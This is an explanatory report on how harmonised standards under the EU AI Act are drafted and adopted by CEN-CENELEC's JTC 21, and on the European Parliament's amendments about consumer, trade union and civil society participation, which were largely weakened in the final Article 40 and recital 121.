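# The European Parliament and civil society's role in AI Act standards

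## How standards work under the AI Act and who votes on them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, bans a small number of uses and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring staff. A company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, check its data and provide for human oversight, but the Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how large an error is tolerable. That detail goes into harmonised standards, which private bodies write at the European Commission's request to help firms comply with an EU law. Only the three European standardisation organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, may write them.

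The EU has legislated for products in this way since 1985, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions. For lifts and pressure vessels, this mostly left engineering questions to engineers. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, so its standards can settle questions that are only partly technical. In 2022 and 2023, Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) therefore took an interest in who writes the standards.

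### From a legal requirement to a standard

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must identify the risks the software poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The software might recommend women slightly less often than equally qualified men. The Act does not specify how large a gap is acceptable, or whether the company must compare men with women only, or also older women with younger men. An engineer needs these answers before testing the software, and a standard could supply them in a clause on test methods that few people outside the field would read.

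The procedure starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission formally asks the European standardisation organisations to write standards for a law. Under Article 10 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), known as the Standardisation Regulation, the Commission sets a deadline and the requirements the standard must meet, after consulting the standardisation organisations and the stakeholder organisations that the EU funds. The standardisation organisations then have a month to say whether they accept. For AI, the Commission issued its request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing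 last updated in October 2026. For the hiring company, the request means that there will be a standard on risk management, but the drafters decide its wording.

JTC 21, the joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up for AI in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its working groups consist of experts, most of whom come through a national standardisation body. Each of these bodies is its country's member of CEN or CENELEC and casts that country's vote. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write them or vote.

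Outsiders see little of this stage. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. The European Commission responded by citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence of balance because it does not show how many of those experts speak for civil society. The Commission concedes that it has no official statistics on the question. The complaint led Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho to call on the Commission to improve transparency, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance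 transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November.

The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could serve for the AI Act's rules on quality management. It rejected the standard because the two texts understand "risk" in fundamentally different ways. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A hiring company that used the ISO definition alone could treat a biased ranking of applicants mainly as a threat to its own sales or reputation, whereas the Act's definition requires it to count the harm to the applicant who missed out on the job.

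Once a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. The national standardisation bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote on the draft. Anyone may comment, and CEN counted 31 national bodies with an online platform for comments in its report for 2025. A women's organisation that disliked the clause on acceptable gaps could object at this stage, if it knew about the draft and could understand it.

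In the classic procedure, the national standardisation bodies then hold a formal vote to accept or reject the final text. CEN-CENELEC has 34 of these bodies (Euronews, 2025), and nobody else votes. Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which amended the Standardisation Regulation, made it law that only representatives of national standardisation bodies may decide to adopt a standard the Commission has requested.

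In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, worried about the delays, allowed the late AI standards to skip the formal vote and go straight to publication after a positive vote at enquiry. They also asked JTC 21 to let small groups of already active experts finish the drafts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). When the formal vote is skipped, JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The women's organisation might then be right about the clause and still see it published unchanged. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. Yet under the reforms in CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, direct publication becomes the default for European standards, with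 a formal vote only if the text changes technically after the enquiry.

Officials of the Commission's AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre, check the finished standard against the law and the request. Their checklist includes, for example, whether the requirements leave room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. A vague clause on bias would probably fail such a check more easily than a precise but lenient one, although the Commission says it will also assess the level of protection. The Commission can refuse a standard, but it does not claim the power to rewrite the technical content.

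If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only once this reference is published. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Following the standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to demonstrate compliance by other means. From publication, the standard also counts as part of EU law, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest can require its disclosure. The Commission considers that this ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes.

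By late October 2026, one AI standard had taken effect as a harmonised standard. EN 18286, on quality management, did so on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It gives the hiring company a presumption of conformity for its quality management system under Article 17 of the AI Act, but not for its risk assessment under Article 9, because the risk management standard was still in preparation. The high-risk rules for hiring systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission may under certain conditions adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules with the same legal benefit.

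Parliament can also intervene at the end of the process. Under Article 11 of the Standardisation Regulation, Parliament or a member state may object that a harmonised standard does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission then decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard. Consumer groups and trade unions have no right to make this objection.

### The four Annex III organisations

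Four European organisations have a recognised place in this system:

- ANEC represents consumers.
- ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, represents workers.
- ECOS, the Environmental Coalition on Standards, represents environmental interests.
- SBS, Small Business Standards, represents small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs).

Annex III organisations are named after Annex III of the European Union's Standardisation Regulation, which sets the conditions for EU funding. They must be non-governmental and non-profit, with a mandate from national organisations in at least two thirds of the member states. The three that represent consumers, workers and the environment must also be independent of industry. The AI Act has its own, unrelated Annex III, which lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring.

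All four organisations follow JTC 21, but some are more active than others. SBS chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. According to the European Commission, ECOS mostly observes. The organisations are therefore involved in the drafting, and an expert who chairs a working group may well shape a text more than a national body that votes on it months later.

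Annex III organisations have narrower formal rights than the national standardisation bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, lists these rights.

| Stage | Annex III organisations | National standardisation bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Technical committee, such as JTC 21 | Attend as observers | Take part as members and vote |
| Working group | Send experts, who have the same rights as other experts | Appoint experts |
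| Public enquiry | Comment and submit an Opinion | Comment and vote |
| Formal vote, where there is one | Comment and submit an Opinion | Vote |

Only the Annex III organisations can submit an Opinion, a short statement that is either favourable or not favourable to a draft standard. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have had this right since 1 January 2017, and SBS since 2 September 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization*, although CEN-CENELEC's page for CENELEC committees still lists only the first three. National bodies can read the Opinion while the ballot is open, and it appears with the results. The technical committee must then consider the Opinion and decides what to do about it. The Opinion is not part of the ballot and cannot change the outcome. An organisation that wants different wording must also submit an ordinary comment.

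In the same slides, ETUC's staff call the Opinion "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and say that ETUC hardly uses it. If a standard skips the formal vote, there is only one occasion to submit an Opinion instead of two.

The official answer to the missing vote is that workers, consumers and small firms can influence their own country's position through its national standardisation body. *Annex III organizations*, from KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, calls this the principle of national delegation, under which each national delegate represents the consensus of all interested parties at home. This works only if those parties take part, and CEN-CENELEC itself concedes that the expertise to represent them nationally is "often weak or absent". ETUC has some 14 to 17 experts for all its standards work, from hairdressers' gloves to AI, and cannot place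 one in each of 34 national bodies.

Money is part of the reason. ETUC describes standardisation as "pay to play", since a firm recovers the cost of taking part by selling compliant products and a trade union does not. EU grants make up some of the difference. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, while SBS received €1.65 million for specific projects. These amounts are for all their standards work, not only AI.

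### What the law requires on participation

The Standardisation Regulation deals with participation in three articles, and the verbs matter more than the lists of beneficiaries.

Under Article 5, the European standardisation organisations "shall encourage and facilitate" "appropriate representation" and "effective participation" for everyone with a stake in a standard, including small firms, consumer groups and organisations that represent workers or the environment. The article applies this duty to proposing and accepting new work, technical discussion, comments on drafts, revision of existing standards, and spreading information about them, but does not list adoption. Recital 23 clarifies that the duty gives stakeholders no voting rights unless the standardisation organisations' internal rules provide for them. For standards that the Commission requests, the 2022 amendment has since ruled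 out stakeholder votes on adoption, whatever those internal rules provide.

A standardisation organisation can meet Article 5 without achieving balance in any particular committee, because the article requires it to make an effort and report on that effort each year. The Commission's AI request also requires a report every six months on how CEN and CENELEC have helped stakeholders take part, which adds scrutiny but sets no quota.

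Under Article 6, national standardisation bodies too must "encourage and facilitate" access for SMEs. The article lists measures such as free drafts and reduced fees only as examples, so the bodies can choose their own. They have firmer procedural obligations to exchange good practice and publish annual reports on what they have done. No equivalent article covers consumer groups' and trade unions' access to the national bodies, which hold the votes.

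Article 7 is the least binding provision. Member states must, "where appropriate", encourage public authorities to take part in national work on standards that the Commission has requested. A labour inspectorate or an equality body may join the national committee on AI, but the article does not require it to.

### How the AI Act passed

These rules were already in force while Parliament worked on the AI Act, and the standards work went ahead at the same time. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 two months after the Commission proposed the law, and the Commission issued the standardisation request three weeks before Parliament adopted its position. Parliament's two rapporteurs, the MEPs who drafted its position and led its negotiations, were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal.

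- **April 2021:** The Commission publishes its proposal.
- **June 2022:** MEPs in the two lead committees, for the internal market and for civil liberties, table more than 3,000 amendments.
- **14 June 2023:** Parliament adopts its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. At Tudorache's request it sends the file back to committee for negotiation, according to the minutes in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).
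- **June to December 2023:** Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission settle the text in trilogue, the negotiation between the three institutions.
- **2024:** Parliament approves the final text on 13 March, and the law appears in the Official Journal on 12 July.

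## What MEPs argued about civil society's role

MEPs tabled more than 3,000 amendments to the AI Act in June 2022, of which at most 32 concerned Article 40, on harmonised standards, or Article 41, on common specifications. MEPs disagreed about how much standards should settle and who should have a say in them. Some wanted to keep questions of fundamental rights out of standards. Others accepted that standards would touch on such questions and sought more influence for consumer groups, trade unions and other civil society organisations. Liberals and the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) mostly trusted technical experts and national standardisation bodies, although the liberal rapporteur Dragoş Tudorache put forward one of the most detailed proposals for civil society.

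Amendments contain the wording MEPs want but usually not their reasons, so readers have to infer much of the argument from what that wording would have changed.

### Keeping rights questions out of standards

Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, proposed limiting what standards bodies may decide. Her Amendment 2127 would have added to Article 40 that harmonised standards for AI in the workplace "shall be limited to technical specifications and procedures". The text appears in *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)* on Parltrack, a database that lists amendments by member.

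If hiring software recommends women slightly less often than equally qualified men, Sippel's amendment would presumably still let JTC 21 describe how to measure the gap, but not decide how large a gap is acceptable. The case for this restriction is strong. Statisticians can agree on the measurement and still disagree about the acceptable gap, and their training doesn't entitle them to settle that question for every job applicant in the EU. Voters can remove legislators who get it wrong, but not the members of a technical committee.

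However, the wording might not have achieved this. The Standardisation Regulation already defines a standard as a kind of technical specification, so a standards body could argue that a numerical limit on bias is a technical specification. The amendment also did not say who else should set the limit. Unless the legislature or an authority set one, the company would choose its own, which a court could later reject.

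Other amendments listed under Sippel would have moved part of the decision to the workplace. Amendment 2078 would have required employers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They would have had to involve representatives of the people affected, including equality bodies and the social partners (trade unions and employers' associations), and give them six weeks to respond. An employer without a detailed plan to reduce the harm could not have used the system. Amendment 2060 would also have required employers to consult workers' representatives and obtain the consent of the employees affected.

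This would give a trade union a say over a particular system in a particular workplace, which is easier to judge than a general clause in a draft standard. But the union would have its say only after the developer had built and tested the software, and the developer would still need to know beforehand what to test for.

Sippel did not want to weaken standards across the board. Under Amendment 2178, a company that had applied harmonised standards would have checked its own compliance before selling the system. Amendment 2179 would have required an outside assessor where standards did not exist, where the company had applied them only in part, or where the Commission had published them with a restriction. Companies that followed a standard would therefore have avoided an outside check, which makes it more important who writes the standard.

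Alexandra Geese, a German Green, responded to the power of standards bodies by proposing stricter checks on products rather than changes to who sits on the committees. Amendment 2160 would have required an independent assessment of every system on the AI Act's own list of high-risk uses, whether or not the company had followed a standard. Amendment 2103 would have barred assessors who had worked for the company in the previous 12 months. A lenient standard would have done less damage because someone outside the company would have examined the product, although the assessor might well have judged it against the same standard. Parltrack's *297 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2021/0106(COD)* contains no amendment to Article 40 itself.

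### More influence, but no vote

Tudorache's Amendment 2555 proposed an advisory forum, a body of outside organisations that would advise a new EU AI Office on, among other things, the development and uptake of harmonised standards. Its membership would consist of:

- one third industry;
- one third start-ups, SMEs and the "innovation environment";
- one third civil society and academia.

The civil society members would have to include organisations for democracy, fundamental rights, consumers, people with disabilities and children. Trade unions and environmental groups were not required. The forum would meet at least four times a year, publish an annual report and elect three co-chairs, one from each third. Members would serve two-year terms, but not two in a row. This would bring in new organisations but also remove people just as they had learned the subject.

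The proposal would have given civil society a permanent place in the AI Act's institutions and a right to comment on standards from outside the standards bodies. This could have helped groups that had good arguments but could not afford years of committee meetings. However, two thirds of the forum's members would have represented various kinds of business, and the forum would have advised the AI Office, not JTC 21. Amendment 2473, also in Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*, would have let forum members attend the Office's management board at the chair's invitation, expressly without a vote.

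No known amendment would have given Annex III organisations a vote on standards. Parltrack's lists for Sippel, Geese, Tudorache and Svenja Hahn, a German liberal in the Renew group, include ten amendments to Articles 40 and 41, none of which includes such a vote. An MEP may still have proposed one, because the numbering allows for up to 22 other amendments to these articles.

### Leaving decisions to experts and national bodies

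As Renew's shadow rapporteur, Hahn negotiated the AI Act for her political group. Her amendments, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, rely heavily on technical practice. Amendment 1850 would have required high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to the extent one can reasonably expect and "in accordance with relevant industry standards". Amendments 1715 and 1830 used similar wording for data quality and human oversight.

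The best argument for this approach is that a law cannot keep up with the technology. Engineers know which tests work and can revise a standard when better tests appear, while Parliament may need years to amend an article. A small company also benefits from having one set of instructions it can use in every country. Parliament's internal market committee made the general economic argument that one European standard can replace as many as 34 national ones (European Parliament, *A standardisation strategy for the Single Market*, 2023).

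"Industry standards" is a broader term than "harmonised standards". It could include practices that companies have agreed among themselves without giving consumer groups or trade unions a chance to comment. One can therefore accept that experts should write the details without accepting that industry should set the benchmark.

Other amendments aimed to speed up standardisation and strengthen links with the standards bodies. Amendment 2125, listed under both Hahn and Tudorache, would have given the Commission six months from the Act's entry into force to request standards for all its essential requirements. The Commission actually sent its request more than a year before the Act entered into force. Amendment 2431, listed under Hahn, would have given CEN, CENELEC and ETSI one seat each on the European AI Board, a body made up mainly of national authorities. It would also have given a seat to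 the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, but none to consumer groups or trade unions.

Hahn did see a problem with small firms' participation. Amendment 2381 would have required member states to support SMEs in standardisation. Under Amendment 358, the definition of AI should be in line with internationally accepted ones, and the Commission should discuss any changes with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

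### The 2022 law on who decides

During the same months, Parliament was amending the Standardisation Regulation, with Hahn as rapporteur. The amendment covers every standard that the Commission requests, for toys and lifts as well as AI. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), only representatives of national standardisation bodies may decide:

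- whether to accept or refuse a standardisation request;
- whether to accept new work items needed to fulfil it;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

The Commission may send requests only to organisations that follow this rule, so CEN, CENELEC or ETSI would stop receiving them if it let anyone else take these decisions.

The Commission gave the reason in a recital of its proposal, an introductory paragraph that explains the law. It warned that "unrestricted participation of any stakeholder" in internal decisions could lead to results that neglect the EU's interests and values. This was a greater concern at ETSI, which companies can join directly, than at CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies. Stopping multinational companies from voting on a standard can serve consumers well, but the rule also excludes consumer groups, which are stakeholders too.

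According to the final text, the national bodies are "best placed" to protect the public interest. They answer to no single company, but this argument depends on national delegation and has the same weaknesses.

MEPs split along left-right lines, with Renew and the EPP on the same side, when they first debated Hahn's report in committee on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *European standardisation, European Parliament starts off in disarray*. Agence Europe reported that they then tabled only about 20 amendments, and that one of the two main trends was to widen the range of participants. Four proposals show how far the groups were willing to go.

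| MEPs | Proposal | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim van Sparrentak and Malte Gallée (Greens), Amendment 19 | National bodies' decisions "shall reflect" consultation and consensus-building with all stakeholders | A recital provides that decisions should take national consultations into account |
| Marc Angel (Social Democrats), Amendment 4 | A recital calling for a multi-stakeholder approach that guarantees the participation of civil society | A recital calls for balanced representation, with no mention of a multi-stakeholder approach |
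| Andrea Caroppo and Maria da Graça Carvalho (EPP), Amendment 16 | National delegations or bodies decide "ultimately" | National bodies decide "exclusively" |
| Virginie Joron (Identity and Democracy, on the far right), Amendment 15 | Only the member states' national bodies decide, after considering the opinions of others | Bodies from outside the EU and the European Economic Area may take part, but should not be able to block a standard that the others support |

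The Greens' proposal came closest to giving civil society a vote. Parltrack's *3 Amendments of Kim VAN SPARRENTAK related to 2022/0021(COD)* shows the duty to reflect the consultation in an article, which would have bound the national bodies. A trade union that had persuaded its national committee could then have objected if its country voted the other way. Under the final recital, the national body need only take the union's view into account and can still reject it.

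Parltrack's *2 Amendments of Marc ANGEL related to 2022/0021(COD)* dates Angel's amendment to 20 May. Parltrack also shows that by July, Hahn's own text for the committee called for a "multi-stakeholder approach" too. The committee backed the report by 43 votes to 1 on 12 July, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament stresses inclusive dimension of standardisation strategy*. The European Parliament's *European standards and European standardisation deliverables* (2022), a summary of the committee's report, still includes the approach, along with a statement that national decisions should reflect consultation. Neither provision remained in that form after the negotiations.

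Anne-Sophie Pelletier of The Left proposed a recital on how standards affect citizens' safety and well-being, and on the need to secure input from all relevant stakeholders, according to Parltrack. This recital too concerned input rather than votes, at least in its opening lines.

MEPs obtained some protection for the Annex III organisations. The exclusive right of the national bodies applies "without prejudice to other advisory opinions", a phrase that was not in the Commission's proposal. This protects the Opinion that Annex III organisations can submit on a draft but gives it no more weight. The final text also replaces the warning about unrestricted participation with a recital describing balanced representation of SMEs and of environmental, social and consumer interests as "essential". A recital can guide how a court reads the law but does not itself create a duty.

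Amendment 17, in Parltrack's *Activities of Andrea CAROPPO related to 2022/0021(COD)*, made a smaller change that may have mattered more. The Commission had also wanted to reserve decisions on the "execution" of standardisation requests to national bodies. The amendment removed that word, and it is absent from the final regulation. Read broadly, "execution" could have covered many choices made during drafting, when Annex III organisations have the most influence.

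Parliament approved the text on 22 November 2022 by 626 votes to 4, with 5 abstentions, according to its own records. Every political group had far more members than the nine MEPs who opposed the text or abstained, so no group can have opposed it as a bloc. By November, MEPs who had disagreed about participation in May had accepted that only national bodies would decide.

The rule has applied since 9 July 2023. The Commission had already sent its AI request by then, but the rule covers every later decision to adopt an AI standard. It also limited what Parliament could realistically ask for in the AI Act. When Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, giving Annex III organisations a vote would have required an exception to a law it had passed almost unanimously seven months earlier.

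### Money and membership in the May 2023 resolution

Parliament addressed civil society's participation in standardisation again in May 2023, a month before it adopted its position on the AI Act. It did so in a non-binding own-initiative resolution on the EU's standardisation strategy. The rapporteur was Adam Bielan, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists.

In one amendment, Angel said that only a limited number of civil society organisations take part in standardisation. He called on the Commission to map the organisations with an interest in the work, with a view to broadening Annex III of the Standardisation Regulation. That could have opened the system to digital rights groups, which have an interest in AI but do not fit neatly under consumers, workers, the environment or small firms. In Amendment 97, he blamed limited funding and asked for "substantial, long-term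 and stable financial support" for consumer groups, according to Parltrack's *16 Amendments of Marc ANGEL related to 2022/2058(INI)*.

Marion Walsmann of the centre-right EPP recognised part of the same problem. In Amendment 102, listed on Parltrack, she welcomed efforts to involve more stakeholders at national level, but noted that not all Annex III organisations have counterparts in all member states. This is a problem for those who defend national delegation, because a consumer or environmental network with no national member has nobody to send to the committee that decides how the country will vote.

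The resolution itself leaned towards the existing division of labour, in which product laws should set essential health and safety requirements and leave the technical requirements to harmonised standards, according to Parltrack. This makes sense for a pressure vessel, because legislators can require that it not burst and engineers can work out how thick the steel should be. The resolution's description of this division does not mention fundamental rights, where the requirement and the technical detail are much harder to separate.

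According to the European Parliament, the resolution addressed the involvement of SMEs and consumer organisations and encouraged small firms to take part at national level. Parliament held that, for harmonised standards, other considerations should take priority over speed. It was also open to further reform of the Standardisation Regulation, beyond the 2022 amendment, if an evaluation showed the need.

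### Who sits in JTC 21

MEPs made these arguments without a count of who was drafting the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory published one in January 2025, using a sample of experts in which 9% came from civil society, 16% from academia, and the rest from companies and other backgrounds. The result fits Angel's claim that few civil society organisations take part, but the sample may not be typical because the confidentiality rules mean outsiders can count only the experts they manage to identify.

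The Commission's figure of more than half does not necessarily contradict this, because it also includes public authorities, academics and independents. The total could pass 50% even if civil society supplied only one expert in ten. An "independent" may also be a consultant whose clients are technology companies.

Neither count measures influence. An expert whose employer pays for full-time standards work can draft text between meetings, while a volunteer from a charity may struggle to read it in time.

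On this evidence, Angel's request for long-term funding addressed a more immediate problem than votes would have. Even with a vote on every draft, ETUC would still need people to read the drafts and propose better wording. A vote would help most where civil society had argued its position in the working group and lost to better-represented interests. The Greens' Amendment 19 would have covered some of those cases without giving civil society a vote.

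## What Article 40 and its recital kept of Parliament's text

The position that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 included two ideas from individual MEPs. Birgit Sippel's limit on workplace standards became a recital, and Dragoş Tudorache's advisory forum became an article, though with a different membership. Parliament also wanted everyone involved in standardisation to ensure a balanced representation of interests. By then the Council had drafted its own passage on participation, and the final law combines it with Parliament's.

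### Four versions of the text

| Text | Participation in standards | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No provision | Nobody |
| Council position, December 2022 | Standards should aim to enhance "multistakeholder governance" | The Commission, in its requests; the standardisation organisations, by giving evidence of their best efforts |
| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | Article 40: "ensure" balanced representation and effective participation. Recitals: openness about who takes part, and a limit on workplace standards | Everyone involved in standardisation; the Commission, by consulting the advisory forum |
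| Final law, 2024 | Article 40(3): "seek" to enhance multi-stakeholder governance. Recital 121: balanced representation should "be encouraged" | Participants in standardisation; the Commission, by consulting the advisory forum |

The Commission's original Article 40 was a single paragraph that gave a presumption of conformity to high-risk systems following harmonised standards. It left participation entirely to the Standardisation Regulation.

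The Council added the phrase "multi-stakeholder governance" to Article 40 in its December 2022 text, which set four objectives for the Commission to include in standardisation requests. One was to enhance such governance, and the Council cited industry, SMEs, civil society and researchers as examples of stakeholders. Six months later the European Parliament adopted seven amendments to Article 40 and its recitals. In Amendment 104, on a recital, Parliament used the Council's phrase and added start-ups and the social partners to the list. In Amendment 440, on the article itself, it instead asked for "balanced representation of interests" and "effective participation" in accordance with Articles 5, 6 and 7 of the Standardisation Regulation.

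Article 40(3) combines the Council's wording, that participants in standardisation "shall seek" to enhance multi-stakeholder governance, with Parliament's wording on "ensuring" balanced representation and effective participation. In the combined sentence, Parliament's "ensure" now depends on the Council's verb "seek".

### From a duty to an aim

Suppose a JTC 21 working group is drafting the test for bias in hiring software, with ten experts from companies and one from ANEC. Under Amendment 440, an outsider could have argued that the participants had failed to ensure balance. The final text only requires them to seek it, so they can reply that they invited a trade union and an equality body, even if neither had anyone to send.

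The difference is smaller than it looks, because Parliament had tied its duty to three articles that mostly require others to encourage and facilitate participation. CEN and CENELEC could have argued that a body complying with those articles also complied with Amendment 440. A court might have disagreed, but Parliament's wording did not clearly require a balanced committee.

Article 40(3) also places the duty on participants, who have little power to fulfil it. An ANEC expert and a Google engineer are both participants, but neither decides who else joins the group. Under the same provision, participants are also to promote investment, innovation, competitiveness and international cooperation, in no stated order of priority.

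The recital changed in a similar way. In Amendment 103, Parliament considered it "necessary to ensure" a balanced representation of stakeholders. Under recital 121, that representation should "be encouraged". But where Parliament had referred only to "all relevant stakeholders", the final recital names SMEs, consumer organisations, and environmental and social stakeholders, the interests that the four Annex III organisations represent.

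Annex III organisations can therefore point to a recital that comes close to naming them. Other groups gain less. The European Commission says that 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit are active in JTC 21. They work on children's rights, equality and algorithms respectively, and none fits easily into the recital's list. The words "in particular" before the list allow for other groups, but these three have to argue that they should be included.

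Parliament had also wanted participants to take account of its general principles for trustworthy AI, such as non-discrimination and human oversight. The final Act moved this into recital 27, which encourages standardisation organisations, among others, to consider ethical principles "as appropriate".

### Disclosure and workplace standards

Amendment 103 also called for transparency about the people and organisations that take part in standardisation. The final Article 40 and recital 121 omit this, and no other provision of the Act replaces it. The closest provision requires the advisory forum to publish an annual report, but that report covers the forum's own activities, not those of JTC 21.

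As a recital, Parliament's sentence would not have forced CEN and CENELEC to publish a list of experts. But it would have made their confidentiality rules harder to defend, because a group that wanted the list could have cited the sentence as evidence that the legislature thought the names should be public.

Parliament had already weakened the workplace limit in Amendment 105, which kept almost all of Sippel's wording but moved it from Article 40 to a recital. The recital said that standards for workplace AI "should", rather than "shall", be limited to technical specifications and procedures. The final Act contains no such limit.

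Other provisions still address some of the concern behind it. In Amendment 9, Parliament wrote that the Act should not affect national labour law or workers' rights to strike and to negotiate collective agreements, and recital 9 of the final Act keeps the substance of that amendment. Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. If a harmonised standard accepted a large gap between men and women in hiring recommendations, a member state could probably still forbid employers from using software with that gap.

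That partly replaces Sippel's amendment, but it protects workers only in countries that act, and it leaves JTC 21 free to set the number in the first place. Article 26(7) also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. Parliament had wanted employers to consult the representatives and try to reach an agreement, but neither version gives workers any say over the standard.

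### The advisory forum

The advisory forum survived the negotiations better than most of Parliament's text on participation. Article 67 establishes it to advise the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which consists of member states' representatives. The Commission must consult the forum when preparing a standardisation request and before adopting common specifications.

Consultation on a standardisation request can matter more than a comment on a draft standard. Before JTC 21 starts drafting, a forum member could ask the Commission to require tests that compare older women with younger men. If the Commission includes this in its request, the drafters have to address it. If the member first raises the point at public enquiry, the drafters may have to reopen two years of compromises to accept it.

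Tudorache's version would have given business two thirds of the seats. The final Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, between SMEs and other companies. This is more favourable to civil society, although academics also count as non-commercial and the Act sets no numbers. The Commission appoints members for two years and may extend their terms to a maximum of four years.

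Five bodies have permanent seats: the Fundamental Rights Agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI therefore sit on the body that advises on the requests they receive from the Commission. They know what JTC 21 can deliver, but they also have an interest in requests that are easy to fulfil. Annex III organisations have no reserved seats.

Parliament's version of the forum was stronger in three respects. It listed the social partners among the stakeholders, required at least four meetings a year instead of two, and did not require a request before the forum could give an opinion. Under the final Article 67, the forum may prepare opinions at the request of the Board or the Commission. Members who object to the direction of a draft standard can raise it at a meeting, but the article does not expressly allow them to issue a formal opinion on their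 own initiative.

The duty to consult the forum also came too late for the most important requests. The Commission sent the first in May 2023, before the Act existed, and replaced it in 2025, but Article 40 has applied only since 2 August 2026. Annex III organisations had a right to be consulted on both requests under the Standardisation Regulation.

### What anyone can enforce

Under Article 40(2), the Commission must ask the standardisation organisations for evidence of their "best efforts" to meet the objectives in that paragraph. Standards must be clear, consistent with standards for other products, and capable of ensuring that AI systems meet the law. The Commission's requests must also cover all the requirements for high-risk systems. Participation is covered in paragraph 3, so the evidence requirement does not enforce it.

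The Council's version would have required CEN and CENELEC to give evidence of their best efforts to meet objectives that included multi-stakeholder governance. The negotiators moved that objective into a paragraph modelled on Parliament's Amendment 440, where the evidence requirement no longer applied to it. On this point, the Council's text would have been easier to enforce than either Parliament's text or the final law.

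The Commission receives some information about participation through the reporting duties in Article 24 of the Standardisation Regulation and in its AI standardisation request, rather than through Article 40(3).

These reports rely heavily on self-reporting. CEN gathered much of the data for its 2025 report through an online survey of its members, the national standardisation bodies. A national body can list free drafts and information events in such a survey without showing that a consumer group changed any clause.

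A poor result also carries no clear penalty. Under the 2022 amendment to the Standardisation Regulation, CEN would risk losing the Commission's requests if it let ETUC vote on an AI standard, but not if it held a meeting that ETUC didn't attend.

The European Commission could in theory refuse to publish the reference to a standard because of how CEN and CENELEC had produced it. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it must ensure that the procedure for developing standards complies with EU law. Yet the criteria it described for the final check all concern content, so a well-written standard from an unbalanced working group would pass. Parliament has the same difficulty, because it can object to a standard only on the ground that the standard does not satisfy the legal requirements.

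Article 40(3) is still useful because participants can cite it when they ask for a translated draft, a longer deadline or a seat in a drafting group. But such efforts began well before the Act existed. SBS and ETUC persuaded JTC 21 to set up its task group on inclusiveness in January 2023.

### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory filed a complaint that sought, under existing law, the disclosure Parliament had proposed in a sentence dropped from the final text. The group relied on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 ruling in which the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argued that the public should therefore be able to see who writes them.

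It asked the Commission to treat JTC 21 much like one of its own expert groups. The Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, consultants would name their clients, and minutes and working documents would be public. The request about consultants had a practical basis, since 24 of the 143 JTC 21 members in the group's own count represented consultancies, according to Euronews.

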